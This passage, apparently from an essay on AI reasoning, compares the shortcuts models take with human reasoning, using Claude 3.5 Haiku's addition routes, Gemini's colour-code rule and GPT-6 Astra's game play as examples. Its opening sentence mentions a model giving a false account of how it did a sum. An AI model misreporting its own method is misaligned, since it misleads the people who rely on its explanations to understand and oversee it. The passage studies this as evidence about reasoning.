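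So a model's false report of how it did a sum doesn't show that it isn't reasoning, unless we say the same about people. It could even count as a similarity. But the objection doesn't explain why models and people take different shortcuts. People who misjudge a pair of stockings are influenced by something that influences most other people, and hardly any of them would solve a puzzle about top and bottom by sorting colour codes. The comparison with people is therefore a good reply to the charge that models only pretend to reason, but it is weak evidence that they reason in a human way.

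### When a different method matters

Whether a model's method matters depends on the claim. For the claim that a model is generally intelligent, Block would accept a method that no person uses, as long as it is more than a stored list of answers, and so would Millière and Rathkopf.

A test covers only some cases, and knowing how a model gets its answers helps predict how it will do on the rest. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes, one that estimates the sum and one that finds its last digit. This works because only one number in a range of ten has the right last digit. For 482,736 + 315,158, an estimate within a range of 8,000 leaves 800 numbers that end in 4. Unless the model has further routes for the digits in between, it will fail, while a child who can carry needs only more time. Yet the model and the child would get the same score on two-digit sums. Similarly, Gemini's rule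 about colour numbers fits every example as well as the intended rule does, and the two give different answers only when somebody changes the colours.

If a model's method differs from human reasoning, the main concern is that its skill may fail at an unexpected point. Each success on something new weakens that concern. When GPT-6 Astra played unfamiliar games using rules it had written in its own shorthand, how well it played was better evidence of its intelligence than how closely the shorthand resembled a human player's thinking. If a model did as well as people on every new variation anyone could devise, its method would no longer be a reason to doubt its intelligence.

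It would still be a reason to doubt that the model thinks like a person, and that matters in practice. A colleague who shares our concept of "top" and "bottom" will usually apply an instruction as we meant it, even in a case neither of us foresaw. If a model follows some other rule, we may not find out until a case where the two rules give different answers. Beger and colleagues say that models need to grasp human abstractions to explain themselves in ways people can follow. They add that a non-human method can sometimes be an advantage, for instance when a system finds patterns in protein sequences that no biologist had thought to look for.
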